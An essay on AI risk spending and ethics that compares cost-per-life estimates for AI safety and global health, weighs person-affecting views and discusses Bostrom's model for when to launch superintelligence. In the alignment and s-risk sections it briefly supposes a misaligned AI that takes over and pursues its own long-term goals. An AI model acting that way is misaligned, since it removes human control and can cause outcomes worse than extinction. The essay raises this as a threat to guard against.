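Shulman and Thornley think longtermism can't guide a democracy, because voters would soon remove a government that followed it fully. If the loss of future generations would be an overwhelming moral disaster, governments should impose huge sacrifices on people today for tiny reductions in the risk. For example, they might cut pensions and medical care to pay for underground colonies whose residents train to rebuild civilisation.

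They also argue that a strong longtermist policy would be only slightly safer than one based on ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which already recommends the best work on AI and pandemics. Further precautions would reduce the risk by less because they overlap with those already taken. Suppose an engineered pathogen has a 1% chance of destroying civilisation, and each of two precautions would halve it. The first would lower the risk by 0.5 percentage points, and the second by only 0.25.

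Refuges would save few people alive now but could help survivors rebuild. Shulman and Thornley think longtermists should persuade voters to pay for refuges voluntarily. An average of $5 a year from each American would raise $1.65 billion annually.

This seems right for a government that spends as little on AI safety as they describe. The argument is also awkward for donors, because private money would achieve less in AI safety if governments started to fund the best work there. MacAskill, in *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (2025), agreed that a broader coalition would support preventing extinction than improving the values that shape the long-term future, which leaves the work on values more neglected.

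### Jones's estimate for AI alone

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones applies the government's question to AI. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each American, which is more than a year's GDP per person. Jones compares this with Covid-19, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a disease that killed about 0.3% of the people it infected.

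Jones's model calculates how much present consumption people should give up to make their own survival more likely. In the baseline case, AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone after ten years. Precautions could remove at most half of that risk, and spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. Under these assumptions, the best level of spending is 15.8% of GDP every year. Jones then ran the model 10 million times with different assumptions. The best level averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in 33.1% of the runs, because the risk was tiny or the precautions hardly worked. In an interview with Gilson (2026), Jones recommended spending at least 1% of US GDP, or more than $310 billion a year.

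The larger recommendations look too high, even on Jones's own assumptions. By Jones's calculation, removing all the removable risk in the baseline case is worth 60% of one year's GDP. Spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years would cost more than one and a half years' GDP and remove only two-thirds of that risk. The model appears to compare ten years of spending with the value of a life measured in single years of consumption, which makes precautions look ten times as worthwhile as they are.

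With that corrected, the best amount to spend against a 1% risk is zero. A 5% risk justifies spending 8.3% of GDP, and it takes a 10% risk to justify the earlier figure of 15.8%. Jones cites a 2024 survey in which AI researchers' median estimates were 5% or 10%, depending on the question's wording. So very large government spending is still justified if those researchers are about right, but Jones's claim that a 1% risk is enough no longer holds.

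### The AI estimate with newer figures

The cost of saving a life through global health has changed little since 2022. GiveWell's recent estimates for its top charities are mostly between $3,500 and $5,500, and GiveWell's *How Much Does It Cost To Save a Life?* includes a 2024 example from Nigeria at $3,000. Each additional dollar may soon do less good as funding grows. GiveWell directed about $427 million in 2025. In *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026), Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) raised its 2026 commitment from $175 million to $1 billion.

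Estimates of AI safety spending are old or rough. Shulman and Thornley put it below $100 million a year, citing an estimate from 2020. In *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, Impatient_Longtermist (2025) compares spending with Jones's recommendations, the lowest of which is about $290 billion a year. Spending more than three orders of magnitude below that would be under $290 million a year.

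The next table starts from Lifland's $375 and changes one input at a time.

| Change to the 2022 estimate | Cost per living person saved |
|---|---|
| Risk of 57%, the average after Soares's Harvard talk in 2026 | $66 |
| Risk of 5%, the lower median in the researcher survey | $750 |
| Risk of 1%, Jones's baseline | $3,750 |
| A fifth of the benefit goes to people not yet born | $470 |
| Safety spending has tripled, with logarithmic returns | $1,125 |
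| Money is as ineffective as Jones assumes | $155,000 |

If we combine a 5% risk, the correction for people not yet born and a tripling of spending, AI risk work costs about $2,800 per life saved. That is slightly better than GiveWell's best example, but the difference is far too small to tell which is more cost-effective.

The last row affects the answer most. Lifland assumed that $3 billion would remove a hundredth of the risk. Jones assumed in the baseline case that a year of US GDP would remove a quarter of it, or about $1.2 trillion per hundredth, which is 400 times as much. Moving from Jones's 1% risk to the researchers' 10% changes the answer only tenfold. Neither cost assumption is based on measurements of what safety work has achieved.

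So even a donor who believes AI is very dangerous needs a reason to think a particular project will reduce the danger before concluding that AI safety is the better donation. Lifland thought the best AI safety grants were much more effective than the last ones a funder would make. A donor who can identify the best grants may therefore do more good than by giving to global health, while one who gives to the field as a whole may do less. The grantmaker Luke Muehlhauser thought Lifland's figure for AI was substantially too optimistic given the projects then available.

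## What Melchin's values imply for AI safety priorities and the pace of AI

All of these estimates count only people alive now, but Melchin also counts future people. She wrote that she cares about people's wellbeing whenever it occurs, and she gives some value to creating happy people. Two commenters on *Why I am probably not a longtermist* nevertheless called her view person-affecting, and one of them thought it left her unconcerned about extinction.

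### Who counts, and for how much

The EA Forum entry *Person-affecting views* gives two versions that the philosopher Derek Parfit distinguished. On the narrow version, an outcome is bad only if it is bad for the people who exist in it. On the wide version, an outcome can also be bad because another attainable outcome would have benefited people more.

For AI, it matters more which people we count. Suppose a disaster in 2060 kills a woman born in 2040. Her death doesn't matter if you count only people alive now, but it does if you count everyone who will exist whatever we do and she is one of them. Melchin seems to hold a third view, on which harm to people who will exist counts fully and creating an extra happy person counts a little.

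The second position is hard to maintain over long periods. In *Debating myself on whether “extra lives lived” are as good*, Holden Karnofsky stages an argument between a utilitarian and a non-utilitarian version of himself. The utilitarian points out that a climate policy affects which sperm fertilise which eggs, so our choices change who exists in the distant future, and hardly anyone alive in 2200 will be someone who would have existed anyway.

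It is also hard to be neutral about adding people. Suppose 5 billion future people have lives worth 8 out of 10. Raising them to 8.1 and adding 5 billion more people at 7 seems like an improvement. Then bringing all 10 billion to 8 seems like another. The result is the original world with twice as many people, so the extra people seem to have some value. Melchin can accept this because she gives created lives some value.

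Melchin gave no figure for how much less a created life counts than an existing one. If its weight is 0.01, a trillion future lives count as 10 billion, which is more than everyone alive today. But if Ord's one-in-six risk for this century recurs every century, humanity would last about six centuries on average, including the one in which it ended. At 10 billion people per century, that makes 60 billion lives, which count as 0.6 billion. More than 90% of the loss from extinction would then be the lives of people alive now.

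Without the discount, those 60 billion people would still outnumber the living by more than seven to one, so Melchin needs both doubts to reach this result. But her doubt about the length of the future usually reduces the total weight of future people much more than the discount does. Karnofsky mentions an estimate that 625 quadrillion people could ever be born. A weight of 0.01 divides that by 100, while a constant one-in-six risk divides it by about 10 million.

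Karnofsky's non-utilitarian suggests that extra lives may matter less beyond some point, or that they may be good without ever outweighing help for people who already exist. The utilitarian replies that enough of any real benefit must outweigh everything else. Karnofsky sympathises with both views and is convinced that AI risk matters mostly because it seems so large and neglected. Melchin could take that position without deciding which view is right.

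### Which AI risks would come first

Melchin published no ranking of AI work, so what follows is inference from her stated values.

On Melchin's values, deaths in the next few decades count in full, whether or not anyone survives. An AI-assisted pandemic that killed half of humanity would be roughly half as bad as extinction, and it may be much more likely. A commenter on *Tom Barnes's Quick takes* (Barnes, 2023) could easily imagine a virus that kills half the population, but not one that reaches everybody in bunkers, remote villages and Antarctica. Someone with Melchin's values should therefore care about AI-enabled weapons and wars even if they can't cause extinction.

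Refuges and plans for rebuilding civilisation lose much of their value, as they do for anyone who counts only living people. They keep some value because Melchin lists permanent collapse as a lock-in, and survivors who could never escape hunger and disease would be at least as badly off as people today.

AI could also cause a lock-in without killing anyone. A brutal dictatorship that used AI to make itself permanent would meet Melchin's test, if we can do something about it in the next few decades. So would a civilisation that ran on vast numbers of suffering digital minds. A comfortable but disappointing future would not. Melchin also sees no value in the "hedonium shockwave" that some longtermists hope for, in which matter across the universe is turned into whatever produces the most pleasure. She would have little reason to support AI safety work whose main appeal was such a future.

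Broad reforms seem less valuable on this view. Melchin wrote that improving institutional decision-making didn't appeal to her except where it could shape or prevent a lock-in within decades. By the same reasoning, an AI governance rule that stops a company or government from seizing permanent control is presumably worth much more than one that makes institutions slightly wiser.

The commenter who asked why Melchin wasn't interested in AI alignment later made a better argument. A misaligned AI might want a very long time to achieve its own goals, and it might find sentient beings useful. Melchin doubts that humanity can make itself safe for long enough to have a vast future, but an AI that had already taken over wouldn't need humanity to be safe. Her discount doesn't weaken the argument either, because it applies to happy lives and not to miserable ones.

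Melchin gave no direct answer in the thread, though she told another commenter that she would respond elsewhere to the point about s-risks. She could still say that the probability is too small or too uncertain to act on. If she doesn't, the commenter is right that her values favour alignment work, particularly work on preventing outcomes worse than extinction.

### Could preventing a catastrophe do harm?

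Barnes argued against effective altruists' shift from talking about longtermism to global catastrophic risks. One of his concerns was that, for longtermists who focus on suffering, reducing these risks "might be net-negative" if the future is bad on average. He referred readers to Melchin's post for more.

The post supports the worry better than the conclusion. Melchin doubted that the future would be better than the present, but never wrote that it would be worse than nothing. She also cared very much about the short-term impact of extinction, and called extinction an obvious example of a bad lock-in.

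Someone with similar values could still end up where Barnes suggests. Karnofsky imagines that humanity's survival leads to a huge flourishing civilisation with 99% probability and an equally huge dystopia with 1%. If created happiness has a weight of 0.01 and created misery counts in full, the possible dystopia slightly outweighs the possible flourishing. The case for preventing extinction would then depend on saving the 8 billion people alive now. That benefit easily outweighs the risk of dystopia if the future is short, but may not if it is enormous. So Melchin's doubt about the length of the future does the most to keep her from Barnes's conclusion.

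Concern for animals makes the problem worse. Barnes's example of a bad future was factory farming continuing indefinitely, and Melchin counts the torture of billions of farmed animals among humanity's wrongs. If AI made factory farming permanent, it would plausibly lock in a world as bad as the present one. Barnes also guessed that relieving farmed animals' suffering does more for those alive today than trying to prevent an AI catastrophe, but said he hadn't calculated it. Melchin didn't say how much weight she gives to animals, so her values don't settle this comparison.

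### Bostrom's argument for speed

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, disagreed with Barnes about what is best for people alive now. He wrote that advanced AI could make their lives more than a thousand times better, so helping them reach that future could be worth far more than conventional charity. He added in a footnote that speeding up AI might then be better than making it safer.

Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, worked through this possibility in detail. About 170,000 people die every day, and AI far more capable than humans might cure disease and reverse ageing. Bostrom therefore compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. If the alternative is never to build it, launching it now raises the life expectancy of people alive today when

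(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

Here *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, and 40 is the average number of years people have left. People would live about 1,400 years on average if they kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. The inequality holds for any risk up to about 97%. If AI raised remaining life expectancy from 40 years to only 60, the limit would be 33%.

We can also wait while researchers make AI safer. Bostrom assumes that the risk starts at *p* and falls by a constant proportion each year. The best time to wait is

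*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

where *r* is the continuous rate at which the risk falls, *m*₀ is the present death rate of 1/40 a year, and *m*₁ is the later rate of 1/1,400. If the formula gives a negative number, the best choice is to launch immediately. Roughly speaking, another year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than the 2.5% of people who would die in the meantime, multiplied by the chance that a launch would succeed. The formula gives these results for a starting risk of 50%.

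| Proportional fall in risk each year | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% |
| 5% | 8.8 years | 32% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 20% | 7.3 years | 10% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3% |

The best wait before launch is short both when safety work is very slow, because delay achieves little, and when it is very fast, because researchers soon finish most of it. If the risk falls by 10% a year, anyone who puts it below 19% today should launch at once. That includes the typical AI researcher in the survey Jones cites. MacAskill's worry that people who fear for their own lives may become accelerationists looks well founded.

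If people care 3% less about each successive year, the 9.4-year wait in the table becomes 11.3 years, because distant centuries of life lose most of their value. But if life after superintelligence would be much better than life now, caring less about later years becomes a reason to launch sooner. Most people would refuse a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately, and accounting for this aversion to risk makes the best waits longer. Giving priority to the worse off makes them shorter, since people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and may not live to see a later launch.

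Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once researchers can study the actual system. He therefore advises reaching the capability quickly, then being ready to pause for a few months or years before deploying it fully ("swift to harbor, slow to berth"). He warns that a badly designed pause could drive development into military programmes or less cooperative countries, or turn into a permanent ban.

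Bostrom presents all this as one way to look at the problem. He leaves future generations for later work and thinks the paper doesn't by itself support any particular policy. In replies on the forum LessWrong, he added that he would not endorse the person-affecting stance all things considered, but that it might be part of a more plausible view.

### Objections and replies

Olle Häggström's *Full speed ahead!* calls this disclaimer "a kind of deniability clause". Bostrom chose to publish this analysis first, and misaligned AI may arrive before he publishes the other one. Häggström has a point about how people will use the paper, since the surgery comparison is easier to remember than the qualifications. But Bostrom's earlier work is among the best-known writing on the value of future generations, so he has hardly hidden that side of the argument.

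Häggström also objects that Bostrom counts people's wellbeing but mostly ignores their preferences. Bostrom acknowledges that grandparents may want a delay for their grandchildren's sake, but thinks this roughly cancels out because the young also care about the old. This reasoning leaves out anyone who cares about people not yet born. Häggström thinks a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone builds superintelligence, and he criticises Bostrom for never mentioning consent. Showing that superintelligence would raise life expectancy doesn't answer this objection, just as good odds don't entitle a surgeon to operate on an unwilling patient.

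A LessWrong commenter noted that Bostrom's simplest model gives the same score to a 97% chance that everyone dies and to a plan that kills 97% of people for certain so that the rest can live for 1,400 years. Nearly everyone would find the plan horrifying, and the gamble is arguably worse, because it would probably leave nobody to carry on. Bostrom replied that the model shows only when life expectancy rises, not that such a risk is acceptable. He added that killing people in a lottery may be morally different from letting technology advance, even if the numbers match.

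Another commenter thought earlier generations would have used the same reasoning to gamble everything on tiny chances of immortality. Others complained that Bostrom never estimates how likely medicine is to extend lives without superintelligence. Bostrom agreed that progress in longevity medicine would justify a longer wait, but thought it had been slow so far.

Bostrom's models include no outcome worse than death, which is their most damaging omission for someone with Melchin's values. One commenter thought it quite likely that powerful people would use obedient AI to keep everybody else in servitude forever. The first inequality is easy to adapt to include such outcomes. Suppose nobody dies in the launch, but there is some chance that people spend their 1,400 years in misery. If a year of misery is as bad as a good year is good, launching is worthwhile only when that chance is below 49%.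 If a year of misery is ten times as bad, the limit is 9%. Neither limit accounts for people born into servitude later.

Another commenter tested what happens if people are willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy for all future generations. In the example where the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, they would wait nearly 20 years instead of 9.4, and the risk at launch would fall from 19% to about 6%. Even a modest concern for the future therefore greatly changes Bostrom's results.

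Matthew Barnett defended the paper and would go further. He thinks we should usually favour the billions of people alive today over speculation about what may happen in millions of years. He argues that if a government stops companies from developing AI that would have cured your cancer, it harms you just as someone would by holding a gun to your surgeon's head. Another commenter replied that failing to help someone is different from harming them, and that we would blame the disease. A third pointed out that rapid AI progress may also harm living people through mass unemployment and concentrated power.

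Barnett admits that his case for acceleration depends largely on the risk being low. He also rejects longtermism because counting 10²³ potential people would make everyone alive negligible in comparison. That argument has little force against Melchin, who already gives created lives less weight and doubts that there will be so many. They would mostly disagree about how dangerous AI is and how much a delay would help.

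### How fast Melchin's values would go

Melchin could accept much of Bostrom's argument. She wants to relieve suffering now, so she would fully count the people who would die during a delay. She gives extra weight to the values of those who suffer most, which fits his concern for the worse off, although she would want to know what those people think of the gamble. She also has no reason to delay AI for centuries just to make an enormous future population slightly more likely.

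But she would reject the assumption that future people don't count at all. She wrote that she very much cares about leaving the world in a good state for future generations, and the 10% test shows how much that can matter. She wants other people's considered values put into practice, across a wide variety of groups, which brings her close to Häggström on consent. She distrusts rough calculations with huge payoffs, so she should be wary of the 1,400-year gain, and she doesn't think it would be a disaster if humanity never reached a transhumanist future. She would probably prefer the more modest gain of 20 years, with its limit of 33%, though even that leaves out lock-ins worse than death.

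Together, these values favour going more slowly than Bostrom's tables suggest, unless the risk is very low or delay would do little to reduce it. They don't favour a permanent ban, because that would give up cures for people who are suffering now, and enforcing it might require a lasting system of control.

Bostrom mentions a much milder option, in which the United States and China agree to suspend large training runs for a limited time. At the present rate, about 15 million people, or 0.2% of everyone alive, would die during a 90-day pause. Even if superintelligence would have saved them all, the pause would be worthwhile for people alive now if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than about 0.2 percentage points.
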